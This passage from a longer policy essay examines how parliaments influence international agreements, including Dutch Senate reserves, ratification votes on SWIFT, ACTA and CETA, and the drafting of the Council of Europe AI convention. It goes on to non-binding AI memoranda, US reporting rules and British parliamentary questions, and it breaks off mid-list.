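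The lower house secured information arrangements more directly. Its digital affairs committee proposed its own on 22 January, and Aerdts accepted most of them on 9 March, as the Tweede Kamer's *Verslag van een schriftelijk overleg* (2026) records. The government's letters mention a reserve only from the Senate. On 13 March Aerdts offered the Senate the same terms as the lower house, so senators gained at most a more detailed version of those terms from their reserve and hearing.

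### What comparison would show an effect

On 9 September 2025, the Senate had already lifted a reserve on a proposed EU regulation on returning migrants after reaching information agreements with the government, again without debate or a vote (Eerste Kamer's *Hamerstukken* (2025)). Dutch reserves may therefore normally be lifted in return for promises of information, but two cases are too few to show whether the promises are useful or whether the government would have made them anyway.

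The two Dutch chambers offer a natural comparison because they deal with the same government on the same file. On the AI Omnibus, they fared about equally. Both received Aerdts's letter of 6 March, and the Senate, despite its reserve, learned about the May agreement too late to act on it. But the lower house has more power over the government in general, so it may only need to ask for what the Senate has to bargain for. A fairer test would look at the Senate alone, comparing proposals on which its committees placed a reserve with those on which they considered one but narrowly decided against it. Researchers could compare how early the letters arrived and how much they contained.

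Researchers could test whether reserves gain parliaments time in Brussels by checking how often ministers postponed their decision on the 79 reserves in Knutelská's data that were still standing when they met. If ministers wait out of custom, they should have done so about as often under majority voting as under unanimity. If they waited mainly when they needed the reserving country's vote, that need would explain the delays.

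Influence over the government's position is harder to establish. Researchers would need cases where a chamber objected to the minister's position when it placed the reserve. As with mandates, they would need to compare the government's instructions to its negotiators from before and after parliament stepped in, and do the same for files where the chamber objected but placed no reserve. If ministers moved just as far without a reserve, the objections had persuaded them and the reserve had added nothing.

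## Whether a vote on a finished treaty gives influence over its content

The Dutch Senate's reserve worked only while other governments were willing to wait. A vote on ratification is stronger, because a government that needs its legislature's approval cannot bind the country without it. In Putnam's theory, negotiators foresee that vote and leave out anything that would make the legislature reject the treaty. Actual refusals to ratify give the theory some support, but governments have also responded to them by redesigning agreements so that they no longer need the vote that blocked them.

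### Three approval powers

In the United Kingdom, ministers ratify treaties, and the Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010 sets out Parliament's role. The government must lay a signed treaty before Parliament for 21 sitting days, which are days when both Houses sit. If neither House passes a resolution against it in that time, the government can ratify. If only the Lords object, the minister can still ratify after publishing reasons. If the Commons objects, the minister must give reasons and wait another 21 sitting days, during which the Commons can object again. There is no limit on how many times the Commons can do this.

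On paper, a determined Commons majority can therefore block a treaty indefinitely. But the act does not guarantee a debate or a vote, the government controls most of the Commons' time, and a treaty can be ratified if neither House objects. In the act's first fourteen years, the Commons never passed a resolution against ratification. The Lords did so in January 2024, when they voted by 214 to 171 that the government should not yet ratify its asylum treaty with Rwanda. The government ratified it three months later.

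The US Constitution requires two-thirds of the senators present to approve a treaty before the president can ratify it. The Senate can attach conditions, such as a reservation that excludes a clause, if the treaty allows them. It has voted down only about 20 treaties since 1789. Senators more often refuse by doing nothing, as they have with the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, which President Clinton sent them in 1994. The two-thirds threshold is high enough to stop a treaty that would require little of the country. In December 2012 the UN convention on disability rights, which drew heavily on existing American law, fell five votes short, 61 to 38.

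The European Parliament has had to consent to most important EU treaties since the Lisbon Treaty took effect in December 2009. It decides by a majority of the votes cast. Its members do not keep a government in office the way a national majority does, so they can reject a treaty without doing much harm to their own parties.

| | UK Parliament | US Senate | European Parliament |
|---|---|---|---|
| What approval takes | No resolution against within 21 sitting days | Two-thirds of senators present | Majority of votes cast |
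| Power over the text | None | Can attach conditions | None |
| How the executive can avoid the vote | Exceptional cases only, but it chooses when to start the clock | Executive agreement | Difficult where Parliament also legislates on the subject |
| Outright refusals | None by the Commons in the first fourteen years, one by the Lords | About 20 since 1789 | Three between 2010 and 2012 |

### How presidents get round the Senate

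Presidents can also bind the United States through executive agreements, which do not go to the Senate for a two-thirds vote. These make up more than nine in ten of the country's international agreements since the Second World War. Some rest on a statute passed by both houses of Congress, some on an earlier treaty, and some on the president's own constitutional powers. Congress usually learns of this last kind from a report afterwards. When the United States joined the Minamata Convention on mercury in 2013, the Obama administration argued that the country needed no new approval because it could already comply under existing law.

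The climate negotiations are a good test of whether the Senate's veto influences a treaty's content. In July 1997, five months before the Kyoto conference, senators voted 95 to 0 for a resolution against any climate treaty that set binding targets for rich countries without new commitments for developing ones. One of its two sponsors was Robert Byrd, whom Carter had sent to Bonn in 1978. Despite this clear warning, American negotiators accepted a protocol without such commitments because developing countries would not agree to them, and Clinton never sent it to the Senate.

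Negotiators learned from this. At the Paris climate conference in 2015, a late draft stated that developed countries "shall" set economy-wide targets for cutting emissions. The American delegation insisted on "should" because a new binding duty of that kind would probably have required Senate approval. The other governments accepted the change, and President Obama joined by executive agreement in 2016.

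So the Senate did influence the Paris text, but by making it less binding rather than by bringing it closer to what any senator wanted. This is the most worrying precedent for anyone hoping that ratification votes will produce stronger AI treaties, because a legislature that can block a treaty gives negotiators a reason to write agreements that do not need its approval.

### What three refusals changed

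#### SWIFT, 2010

SWIFT, a Belgian company, carries payment messages between banks. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Treasury subpoenaed its data to look for terrorist financing. When SWIFT moved its European data off American servers, the Treasury needed an agreement with the EU. EU ministers approved an interim one on 30 November 2009, the day before the Lisbon Treaty gave the European Parliament a veto.

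Parliament rejected the original agreement on 11 February 2010 by 378 votes to 196, despite lobbying by the US Secretary of State, Hillary Clinton. The two sides reached a new agreement by the end of June, and Parliament approved it on 8 July by 484 to 109. The new text required the EU's police agency, Europol, to check each American request before SWIFT handed over any data. It also provided for an EU overseer in Washington who could block searches, and contained fuller provisions on legal redress. The Treasury kept what it most wanted, bulk transfers and the right to hold unused data for up to five years.

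This case is the best evidence for the value of a veto, because the same parliament got a different text within five months. The checks, though, proved weaker than members had hoped. In 2011 Europol's own data protection supervisors found that the American requests were too general to verify properly and that Europol had approved them all. Parliament could not withdraw its consent. In October 2013, after Edward Snowden's disclosures about American surveillance, it voted to ask the Commission to suspend the agreement, and the Commission declined.

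The refusal also affected other talks. In May 2010 Parliament postponed its vote on agreements giving the United States and Australia access to airline passenger records, and the Commission went back to negotiate new ones. This time Parliament influenced the talks without rejecting an agreement, as Putnam's theory predicts.

#### ACTA, 2012

The Anti-Counterfeiting Trade Agreement (ACTA) was a treaty on enforcing trademarks and copyright that the EU, the United States, Japan and eight other countries negotiated in secret. In March 2010, a month after the SWIFT vote, the European Parliament passed a resolution by 663 to 13 demanding access to the drafts and threatening to go to court. The negotiators published a draft in April. By the end of the year they had dropped the most disputed proposals, which would have pushed internet companies to police their users and cut off repeat offenders.

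Parliament probably contributed to these changes, but it is hard to say how much, because leaked drafts had already caused an outcry in several countries and some of the negotiating governments also disliked the internet provisions. Large street protests followed the treaty's signature in January 2012, and on 4 July Parliament rejected it despite the concessions, by 478 votes to 39, with 165 abstentions.

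The parties did not renegotiate ACTA after the European Parliament rejected it. The treaty needed six ratifications and had none at the time of the vote, so the rejection effectively ended it. Japan ratified three months later, but no other party followed. The vote instead affected the next negotiation. An early draft of the EU's trade agreement with Canada had copied several of ACTA's enforcement clauses, and the final text left most of them out. In the United States, the Obama administration had treated ACTA as an executive agreement and never asked the Senate to approve it.

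#### Wallonia and CETA, 2016

One regional parliament had a veto over the EU's trade agreement with Canada, known as CETA. The Commission had thought the EU could conclude CETA alone, but in July 2016, under pressure from national governments, it agreed to treat CETA as a "mixed" agreement, which the member states must also ratify. Belgium's federal government could not sign without its regions' permission. On 14 October the parliament of Wallonia, a region of about 3.6 million people, voted 46 to 16 to refuse, mostly because of the special courts in which foreign investors could sue governments. A summit planned for 27 October had to be cancelled, and the EU and Canada signed on 30 October.

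The text of the main treaty did not change. Wallonia got a stronger version of a joint statement on interpreting the treaty, which the EU and Canada were already preparing. It also got a Belgian promise to ask the EU's Court of Justice whether the investment courts were lawful, and the court ruled in 2019 that they were. The Walloon parliament had set out its objections in a resolution in April 2016, six months before the vote, but the negotiators had already finished the text by then.

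The longer-term effect was that parliaments like Wallonia's lost their vote on some trade agreements. After a separate court ruling in 2017 clarified which subjects the EU could handle alone, the Commission split trade and investment protection into different agreements. The trade agreement with Japan contained no investment courts, so it needed the European Parliament's consent but no national votes. Even where national parliaments still vote, rejecting an agreement may have little effect. Cyprus's parliament voted against CETA in 2020, but its government did not formally notify the EU that it could not ratify, and most of the agreement continued to apply provisionally.

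Legislators gained the most influence over the SWIFT agreement, because the American government badly needed it and could accept the changes the European Parliament wanted. With ACTA, Parliament faced eleven parties with less at stake, and its veto could only end the project. Wallonia objected to CETA after seven years of talks among 28 governments and Canada, when reopening one chapter would have invited the other parties to reopen others. A multilateral AI treaty resembles ACTA and CETA much more than SWIFT.

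### How governments wrote the Council of Europe's AI convention

The Council of Europe's Committee on Artificial Intelligence negotiated the convention in ten meetings between April 2022 and March 2024. The Council's 46 member states took part, along with the EU, observer states such as the United States, Canada and Japan, and six other countries. Civil society groups, companies and other Council of Europe bodies could attend the plenary meetings and submit comments.

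They could not attend the drafting, because in September 2022 the committee left the text to a drafting group open only to potential parties (the governments and the EU). Statewatch's *Council of Europe Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, relying on the news site Euractiv, reports that the United States had asked for this to keep countries' positions from becoming public. Euractiv's anonymous sources also claimed that the committee never formally made the decision, and that the secretariat recorded it in the minutes as if it had.

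The official record differs. The Council of Europe's *3rd Plenary Meeting* (2023), the report of a January 2023 session, records that the chair reminded members they had decided the matter in September. Six organisations asked to join the drafting group or at least to watch it. Four member states supported closer observation, but the committee kept its rule. The chair promised that a plenary would precede and follow each drafting session, and that everyone would get the new text within days, with reasons for the changes. In a July 2023 statement, Digitale Gesellschaft (2023), a Swiss digital rights group, and other organisations complained that they were still excluded from both the formal and informal drafting meetings.

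Legislators had no better access than campaigners. The Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly, made up of members of national parliaments, advises on draft conventions but cannot veto them. Its representative in the talks was Thórhildur Sunna Ævarsdóttir, a member of Iceland's parliament. She writes in *Draft Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that she attended several plenaries and submitted written proposals but could not enter the drafting group.

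#### Private companies

The most disputed question was whether the treaty would cover private companies as fully as public authorities. Draft texts show how the answer moved.

| Version | Treatment of private companies |
|---|---|
| Zero draft, 2022 | Rules only for AI that the public sector operates |
| December 2023, option A | Same rules for public and private |
| December 2023, option B | Rules for public authorities; states take "appropriate steps" on private entities |
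| December 2023, option C | Rules for all in principle; states deal with private risks progressively |
| Shortly before the last meeting, March 2024 | New options letting a state opt out for private entities |
| Final text | States must "address risks and impacts" from private actors and declare how |

*EU's AI ambitions at risk* (2023), a repost of a Euractiv article, describes an American-led push to leave companies out of the treaty. Statewatch also published governments' comments from September 2022. Several delegations wanted the treaty to cover the private sector, but the British comments did not ask for this. British officials wrote them while the country was between governments and labelled them "initial official-level views". British ministers may not have approved them, and members of parliament could learn of them only from a leak.

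Article 3 of the final convention, reproduced in the European Commission's *Annexes to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025), lets each party either apply the convention's main principles and duties to companies or take "other appropriate measures", and requires it to declare which. Ævarsdóttir reports that the drafting group introduced this choice at the very end, with no meaningful discussion in plenary. She preferred option A but would have accepted an opt-out under strict conditions, because the full rules would then have applied to companies unless a state refused them. The final version makes neither choice the default.

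In return, the compromise requires parties to report to one another on what they do about private companies, first within two years of joining and then periodically.

#### National security

The draft published on 18 December 2023 contained four options for national security. Under the strictest, a state could restrict the treaty's rules where this was necessary to protect essential security interests. Under the first option, a state did not have to apply the treaty to AI that protects those interests if the state acted consistently with international law and respected democratic institutions.

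The final text is close to the first option, with two changes that favour governments. It drops "essential" and replaces "if" with "with the understanding that". The original wording set a condition that critics could say a government had failed to meet, while the new wording is closer to an assumption that the government will meet it. The convention excludes national defence entirely, and the reporting duty does not cover the national security exemption.

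The meeting reports do not show who asked for which words. The Council of Europe's *7th Plenary Meeting* (2023) lists the issues that delegations raised in October 2023 but does not name the delegations. Its *10th Plenary Meeting* (2024) records that at the last session the committee "examined, discussed and approved" the text as revised by the drafting group. The Council of Europe's agenda for that session, *10th Meeting* (2024), marks the drafts as confidential. Ordinary members of national parliaments could read the December draft, but not the versions in which governments settled these two questions.

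#### The Assembly's eleven amendments

The committee sent the finished text to the Council of Europe's Committee of Ministers, which represents the governments, on 15 March 2024. The ministers passed it to the Parliamentary Assembly five days later, and the Assembly adopted its opinion on 18 April under its urgent procedure. The Assembly's *Draft framework convention on artificial intelligence* (2024) proposes eleven amendments, including a test of necessity for the security exemption, a right to human review, protection for whistleblowers, a stronger duty to ban uses of AI incompatible with human rights, and a new article inviting national parliaments to help review how the convention works.

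The ministers adopted the convention on 17 May without any of the Assembly's eleven amendments in its text. The Assembly would have accepted having one of them, a mention of judicial review, in the explanatory report instead. Several would only have restored wording that the drafting group had removed from the December draft, such as the articles on health and the environment and on whistleblowers.

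Negotiators are supposed to anticipate what legislators will reject, but the reverse happened over private companies, the subject legislators cared about most. The Assembly did not even propose an amendment, and Ævarsdóttir thought it unrealistic to expect more than 50 governments to reopen a compromise that had been so hard to reach.

The Assembly may have had more influence at the start. In 2020 it called for a binding treaty on AI that covered private companies, and a year later the governments set up the committee to write one. But work on the idea had begun in 2019, so the Assembly was supporting a project governments were already considering.

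### Who gets a vote on the AI convention

The EU signed the convention in Vilnius on 5 September 2024, the day it opened for signature. The European Parliament consented to it on 11 March 2026 by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions. The Council of Europe (2026) reports that the EU ratified it on 15 May.

The European Parliament's vote came almost 22 months after ministers had adopted the text. Cepeda and Cunha (2026), in *Recommendation on the draft Council decision on the conclusion*, set out the case for consent on behalf of the two committees responsible, which had backed consent by 77 votes to 19. They point out that the convention, unlike the EU's AI Act, has no explicit requirement for human oversight. The Parliamentary Assembly had pointed out much the same gap two years earlier, when governments could still have filled it, but by 2026 members of the European Parliament could only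 note it. Parliament's resolution gives consent in one sentence, without conditions.

Even members of the European Parliament who wanted a stronger treaty had little to gain by refusing consent to the Council of Europe's AI convention. The EU had decided to implement the convention only through the AI Act and other EU laws, so a refusal would not have changed any rule inside the EU or reopened the text for anyone else.

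The European Parliament probably influenced the convention more through ordinary law-making than through its vote on the finished treaty. The Commission negotiated under a mandate from the member states to keep the treaty consistent with EU law, and according to Statewatch the EU wanted to finish the AI Act first. Parliament was amending the act during the same months, so any changes it secured limited what the Commission could accept in the treaty negotiations. This is an inference from the timetable, and confirming it would require the Commission's instructions and drafts.

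#### Why national parliaments in the EU have no vote

No EU member state has signed the convention, although all 27 belong to the Council of Europe. According to the Council of the EU's *Council Decision on the signing, on behalf of the European Union* (2024), the convention overlaps so much with the AI Act that joining it could affect common EU rules, so the EU has exclusive power to sign and "only the Union should become a party". Because the EU would join alone, national parliaments in the EU have no ratification vote. If governments had treated the convention as a mixed agreement, as they did CETA, the member states would have had to ratify it too.

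The Council of the EU's *End of Written Procedure* (2024) records that 24 governments voted for the decision and three abstained, but does not name the three. In an attached statement, Portugal argued that the convention also covers matters on which the EU and its members share power, especially those that the AI Act leaves out. Its main example was national security, which Portugal argued the convention does not exclude completely, because security activities are still expected to comply with human rights law.

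The European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2024) reached the Austrian parliament on 26 June, and the ministers' representatives finished voting on 28 August, by written procedure and without a meeting. A national parliament that wanted to keep its vote on the treaty therefore had nine weeks, mostly in the summer recess, to persuade its minister. When the result reached the Austrian parliament on 29 August, its members had lost that vote, and many of them may not have known it was at issue.

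This resembles the pattern Moravcsik described, because 24 governments approved an arrangement that spared them a debate at home. But the legal argument is serious, and the 27 parliaments would have voted only after the text was final. They would have faced the same yes-or-no choice as Wallonia, with the same risk of years of delay.

National parliaments may yet get a vote on the convention. It sets up a Conference of the Parties, a regular meeting of its members that can interpret the text and propose changes, and the EU wants 27 votes there. If the EU fails to get them, the decision asks the Commission to propose that member states join the convention alongside the EU. France insisted in its statement that the Commission must then make that proposal, but the Commission promised only to "consider other appropriate courses of action". The Council of the EU's *Council Decision on the conclusion,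 on behalf of the European Union* (2025) repeats the arrangement.

#### The UK, the US, Canada and Japan

The United Kingdom and the United States signed on 5 September 2024, and Canada and Japan on 11 February 2025. None of them had ratified by October 2026, according to the Dutch Treaty Database.

In Britain the convention has reached Parliament mainly as a subject for questions. Parallel Parliament's *AI Superintelligence Debate* (2026) records that Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, asked on 3 February when the government would ratify it. He asked again on 23 June, in the debate that the UK Parliament published as *Artificial Intelligence*, which suggests that the 21 sitting days had not yet begun. Only the government can start that period, and it can wait years to do so. The UK Parliament's *Council of Europe Convention, adopted at Magglingen/Macolin on 18 September 2014* (2026)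 shows that a treaty against match-fixing came before the two Houses in June 2026, more than eleven years after its adoption.

The Biden administration signed the AI convention with four and a half months left in office and did not send it to the Senate. A later president could send it, as George W. Bush did with the Council of Europe's convention on cybercrime, which the Senate approved in 2006. Or a president could argue that existing law is enough to comply and join by executive agreement, as Obama did with the mercury convention. The flexible clause on private companies that American negotiators pushed for would strengthen that argument.

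The Canadian government's policy is to lay treaties before the House of Commons for 21 sitting days before ratifying them, but no statute requires this, and a vote against a treaty would not bind ministers. Japan's constitution requires the Diet, its parliament, to approve treaties. The treaty database records signatures and ratifications, not whether a government has sent a treaty to its legislature, so for these two countries it shows only that neither has completed ratification.

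The remaining votes matter because the convention takes effect only after five signatories have ratified it, including at least three member states of the Council of Europe. The EU counts towards the five but not the three, and its members have not signed. So the convention will not bind anyone until at least three states such as the United Kingdom, Norway, Switzerland, Ukraine or Iceland have ratified it.

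Their legislatures can't rewrite the text, and the convention rules out almost all reservations. But it leaves each country to decide one important question, how to treat private companies. Norway declared when it signed that it would apply the main principles and duties to them in full. Ukraine chose "other appropriate measures". The EU promised to apply the principles through the AI Act, but six weeks after ratifying the convention it postponed that act's rules for high-risk systems. A parliament with a ratification vote could make its approval depend on a declaration like Norway's, which the Parliamentary Assembly has asked all the Council's member states to make. This would give the parliament real influence over what the treaty requires. But parties can amend their declarations at any time, so the parliament would also need a promise that the government would not change its declaration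 without coming back to parliament.

Parliamentarians can also be drawn into promoting a treaty, which makes it harder for them to threaten to reject it. In December 2025, members of European parliaments met in London for a conference on AI. The Council of Europe's *CAI Chair Participates in Parliamentary Conference on Artificial Intelligence in London* (2025) reports that the chair of the negotiating committee spoke there about how parliamentarians could promote the convention's ratification and implementation.

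*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026), a survey of national rules on general-purpose AI models, finds that the convention addresses AI systems in general and creates no duties specific to those models. Eight of the surveyed jurisdictions negotiated or signed the convention, and none took on such a duty as a result. Even if legislators won good terms for ratification, the treaty would give them little to vote on concerning the most capable models.

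### What the drafting records would have to show

The clause on health and the environment shows how little the public documents reveal about governments' positions. It was in a draft of January 2023 but had been dropped by October, when some delegations asked for it to be restored. It returned in the December draft, with the words "and the environment" in brackets because governments had not agreed on them. By March 2024 it had been dropped again, leaving a mention in the preamble. At least one government must have wanted the clause and at least one must have opposed it, but the published reports do not identify either.

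The committee's files probably contain much of the answer. The September 2022 comments that Statewatch leaked were arranged by delegation. Similar sets from January to March 2024 would show what each delegation wanted in the final weeks, as would the reasons for each change that the chair had promised to circulate after every drafting session. Neither would be enough to show that a legislator had changed a clause, because a government may hold a view for its own reasons. Researchers would also need the dated instructions that ministries sent to their delegations, and the dates on which ministers briefed their parliaments or members raised the point.

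The clearest evidence would be a delegation that changed its position at its own parliament's request, using words that no other government had already proposed. A search could start with Ævarsdóttir's written submissions, since she commented on the treaty's scope throughout the talks. She also welcomed two late additions, the duty to report on private companies and a twelve-month deadline for the Conference of the Parties to adopt its rules. If she asked for either in her submissions before a government did, then a legislator helped to write at least one clause of the convention.

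## Parliamentary questions and AI commitments that need no ratification

Governments have put most of their promises about AI into texts that no legislature approves. In evidence on the UK Parliament's website, the treaty lawyer Jill Barrett told a House of Commons committee that a treaty differs from a non-binding text because its parties intend it to bind them under international law. The two can otherwise look much the same. Governments therefore decide, through their choice of wording, whether their legislatures' treaty powers apply.

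### AI policy without treaties

Twenty-eight countries and the EU signed a declaration on the risks of the most advanced AI at Bletchley Park in November 2023. In Seoul the following May, governments agreed to link their AI institutes, and sixteen developers published promises about testing their models. Summits in Paris (2025) and New Delhi (2026) produced further declarations. None of these texts needed ratification, nor did the arrangements under which the institutes share methods and findings.

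States also sign memoranda with each other. The United States signed a Technology Prosperity Deal with the United Kingdom in September 2025. It signed similar deals with Japan and South Korea in October, partly to align their approaches to regulation and standards, according to the White House's *The United States Signs Technology Prosperity Deals with Japan and Korea* (2025). Cole Donovan, a former State Department official, told the American Institute of Physics that these memoranda have much in common with the quantum cooperation statements of the first Trump and Biden administrations. The United States already had formal science agreements with Japan and South Korea, although the one with Japan was close to expiring.

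The World AI Cooperation Organization is an exception because it rests on a founding agreement, which governments signed in Shanghai, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026). Many constitutions require legislative approval before a state joins an international organisation, so some parliaments may get a formal vote on joining, which they never had on the Bletchley declaration.

### The technology deal with Washington

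The White House's *Memorandum of Understanding Between the Government of the United States of America* contains the full text of the British deal, which covers AI, nuclear energy and quantum technology. On AI, the two governments intend their institutes to develop best practice in measuring models and to exchange staff. The text uses "Participants" instead of "parties" and "intend" instead of "agree". One clause rules out legally binding obligations, and another rules out commitments to spend money. The spending clause weakens a power that legislatures normally keep over non-binding deals, because the deal includes no promised funding for members to refuse. Agencies can pay for joint projects from budgets that the legislature has already approved.

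The deal builds on a US–UK trade arrangement, the Economic Prosperity Deal, where Parliament's difficulties began. On 14 May 2025 a minister, Baroness Jones, told the Lords that there would be a vote on the trade deal's legal framework. She corrected this in a letter the next month, explaining that she had meant the government would present the deal and any implementing legislation to Parliament "in due course" (Jones, 2025). In July the Commons Business and Trade Committee asked the government, in a letter published by the UK Parliament, to guarantee a debate on the final agreement. The government replied on 22 July, in a letter also published by Parliament, that the talks had "not followed a conventional path" and promised regular written updates.

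Ministers signed the technology memorandum at Chequers on 18 September, during the Commons' autumn recess. On 10 October an MP asked what progress the government had made in negotiating a new science and technology partnership with the United States. Parallel Parliament's *Science and Technology* (2025) records that the minister, Kanishka Narayan, replied that the government had already announced one. In answer to a question about monitoring, recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Trade Agreements* (2025), the government referred to a ministerial working group, which the two governments intended to set up within six months of the memorandum taking effect.

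The memorandum takes effect only alongside "substantive progress" on the trade deal, so members could not tell from the text when those six months would begin. The United States then suspended the technology deal on 15 December, according to *Tracking Trump's Trade Deals*, a list kept by the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank.

Thirty days later, asked about the deal's current legal status, Narayan replied that it created no legally binding obligations and represented a political understanding between the two governments (Parallel Parliament, *Trade Agreements*, 2026). This was accurate, but he did not mention the suspension. In March 2026 another minister, in an answer on the UK Parliament's record, cited the signing of the deal as an example of Britain's international work and did not mention the suspension either. An MP was still asking about progress on the working group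 in May (UK Parliament, 2026).

Parliament never voted on the memorandum. Members learned of it from a public announcement, and the answers to their questions added little to the published text.

### The declaration Britain refused to sign

The UK's refusal to sign the Paris summit declaration in February 2025 was one of the clearest positions it has taken in AI diplomacy, but it left Parliament with no British commitment under it to examine. In an answer on the UK Parliament's record, a minister told an MP on 7 March that the government agreed with much of the declaration but had been unable to "reach agreement on all parts" of it. The minister did not identify those parts, but mentioned that Britain had signed other texts at the summit, on sustainability, cybersecurity and the workforce.

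Lord Effingham raised the refusal again in the Lords on 7 July, and Baroness Twycross, the Minister for Gambling and Heritage, promised to write to him. In her letter of 24 July, Twycross (2025) wrote that the government felt the declaration lacked practical clarity on global governance. A government spokesperson had given journalists the same reason at the time of the summit. Parliament received it in writing more than five months later, and no vote followed.

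Under a duty to report memoranda, members would have learned promptly about the technology deal, but the duty would not have helped with Paris, because a government that declines to sign has no instrument to report.

### What the US government must report

The United States has the most developed reporting rule among the cases here. The Case-Zablocki Act of 1972 required the State Department to send Congress the texts of binding agreements that had not gone to the Senate as treaties. An amendment that took effect in September 2023 extended it to "qualifying" non-binding instruments. The Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements and Non-binding Instruments* (2026) explains how an instrument qualifies. It must involve a foreign government, an international organisation or another foreign entity, and it must also meet one of two conditions:

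- it could reasonably be expected to have a significant impact on US foreign policy; or
- the chair or the most senior opposition member of the Senate or House foreign affairs committee has written to the Secretary of State about it.

The State Department judges significance by factors such as whether the instrument matters to relations with another country, affects the rights of people in the United States, or attracts interest in Congress. The opposition can request texts by letter without a majority. In April 2025 the senior Democrat on the Senate committee did so for detention arrangements with El Salvador, and the State Department included the texts in its report the following month.

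The department must report each instrument to Congress twice, by the end of the month after it is signed and again by the end of the month after it takes effect. Congress may therefore wait between one and two months for each report. For a memorandum signed on 18 September, for example, the first report is due by the end of October. Even if the department met every deadline, Congress would learn of the text too late to influence its wording, although members could still influence how the government carries it out.

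The department often misses its deadlines. *International Commitments* (2026), an audit by Congress's watchdog, the GAO, found that the department reported 311 agreements and instruments between October 2023 and March 2025. It reported 90 of them late, by an average of 2.3 monthly reports. It was late with 25 per cent of non-binding instruments and 30 per cent of binding agreements. It also missed the 120-day publication deadline about half the time, and it spreads the texts and their legal authorities over four web pages that cannot be searched together.

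Some of the gaps are in the law itself. Agencies need the State Department's approval to conclude a binding agreement, but not a non-binding one. They also make the first judgement about whether an instrument is significant, though the department may question it. The monthly reports go to party leaders and the foreign affairs committees, but the act does not require the department to send them to the committees that deal with technology.

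The act also exempts instruments that rest on the legal authority of the Defense Department, the armed forces or the intelligence agencies. This matters for AI because much of what governments share about frontier models concerns national security. The exemption does not cover every military text, and the State Department reported a multilateral understanding on the responsible military use of AI, relying on the president's general power to conduct foreign affairs.

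The US State Department's *Information described in 1 USC 112b(a)(1)(A)(iii) and (B)(iii)* (2026) is one of the monthly lists that Congress receives. It contains the twelve instruments that the department reported on 30 January 2026 as having become operative. Five concern the transfer or removal of migrants, five concern health, and none concerns AI. The list includes a joint fact sheet from talks with Australia, so a text need not look like an agreement to qualify. It also includes a diplomatic note to Guyana dated 25 November, which should have been reported a month earlier under the ordinary deadline. The department gives one statement of legal authority for all twelve, citing the president's power over foreign affairs.

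The technology deal with Britain shows another weakness. The deadline for publishing an instrument runs from the day it takes effect, so a memorandum that a government suspends before then need never appear on the department's website. The White House published the British text anyway, but the act set no deadline for doing so.

### Promises that companies make to the White House

The Case-Zablocki Act does not apply to promises that American companies make to their own government, because no foreign party is involved. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and a group of AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's name for AI in general), a set of voluntary commitments.

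Congress had no formal part in deciding what the companies should promise. The accord needed no vote in Congress, and the act gave members no right to see a draft. Congress could have held hearings, and it can still write the commitments into law or refuse to fund federal work on them.

The accord is a domestic arrangement, but such promises affect diplomacy. British testing also depends on voluntary access. Woollacott (2026), in *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*, reports that the UK's Joint Committee on Human Rights found that developers deal with the AI Security Institute voluntarily and that the institute has no statutory power. When two governments agree to share what their institutes learn, part of what they offer each other therefore depends on companies choosing to cooperate.

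### What the UK government chooses to report

British law requires ministers to lay treaties before Parliament but sets no such rule for memoranda. In April 2022 the government set out its plan to send asylum seekers to Rwanda in a memorandum. The House of Lords International Agreements Committee objected that the safeguards for asylum seekers were not legally enforceable and that Parliament had not been able to scrutinise the deal, according to Wired-Gov's *Lords Committee expresses significant concerns about UK-Rwanda asylum arrangement* (2022). The Lords voted on the policy as an international agreement only after the government replaced the memorandum with a treaty.

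The committee had already recommended that the government deposit significant memoranda with Parliament. Irish Legal News' *UK* reports its warning that scrutiny would otherwise become optional. In September 2025 the committee reviewed the whole system and concluded that the government has too much discretion to act in ways that avoid detailed scrutiny (Wired-Gov, *Treaty scrutiny in Westminster*, 2025). Writing as its chair, Goldsmith (2025) sets out the committee's case in *Treaty scrutiny* and finds successive governments' objections to reform unconvincing.

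The government responded that it would treat a significant non-binding instrument "like all other significant policy commitments" and give Parliament "appropriate and timely information". In the Lords debate of 16 March 2026, recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Treaty Scrutiny in Westminster (International Agreements Committee Report) Debate* (2026), a peer pointed out that the government would itself decide which commitments were significant, and added that "Information is not scrutiny". Baroness Chapman, replying for the government, admitted to being a poacher turned gamekeeper. Her remark suggests that reform is slow because parties tend to like ministerial discretion more once they hold it.

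Under the American rule, one opposition senator can force the government to produce a text. British committees can ask for a text, publish a refusal and call the minister, but their request does not legally oblige the government to produce it.

### What questions can achieve

When members have no vote on a commitment and the government has no duty to report on it, they mostly have to ask questions. Political scientists usually say that members use questions to get information, put a subject on the agenda, and create a public record.

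The information matters most to parties outside government, which cannot ask their own ministers in private. In *Parliamentary Questions and Oversight in the European Union*, Proksch and Slapin (2011) found that members of the European Parliament ask more questions when their parties are in opposition at home. This fits the idea that parties use questions to get information they lack, but it does not show whether the answers help.

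There is also some evidence that opposition parties can influence the agenda. In *Who sets the agenda and who responds to it in the Danish parliament?*, Green-Pedersen and Mortensen (2010) found that opposition parties were freer to concentrate on subjects that suited them, while governing parties more often had to respond. A government can respond to a subject without changing its policy, so this is evidence that opposition parties can affect what a government pays attention to, but not that they can affect its negotiating position.

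The public record has a slower effect. An answer commits a minister to a version of events that members, journalists and courts can later compare with the facts. The Lords exchange on the trade deal is a small example. Jones had said on the record that there would be a vote, so she had to correct this on the record, and members learned not to expect one.

Ministers often avoid answering questions. *Can't Answer? Won't Answer?* (Bull and Strawson, 2020) analysed Theresa May's replies to the leader of the opposition at Prime Minister's Questions and found that she replied directly to only about 11 per cent of his questions. Those sessions are a televised contest, so the figure is a poor guide to written answers, which officials draft and which usually contain more facts. *Equivocal Communication* (Bavelas and colleagues, 1990) argues more generally that people become evasive when every direct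 answer would have bad consequences for them. Ministers are often in this position during negotiations, because a clear answer may give away a concession and a refusal to answer looks secretive.

### Twelve answers on international AI policy

A small sample shows how this works for AI. It consists of six written answers to members of the UK Parliament between March 2025 and September 2026, and six replies from one Lords exchange on 23 June 2026. It is not a random sample, and it covers one country. Each answer falls into one of four groups:

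- a **position**, if the minister stated what the government seeks, accepts or refuses on a particular point;
- an **instruction**, if the minister disclosed what negotiators had been told to do;
- a **general aim**, if the statement was compatible with almost any negotiated text;
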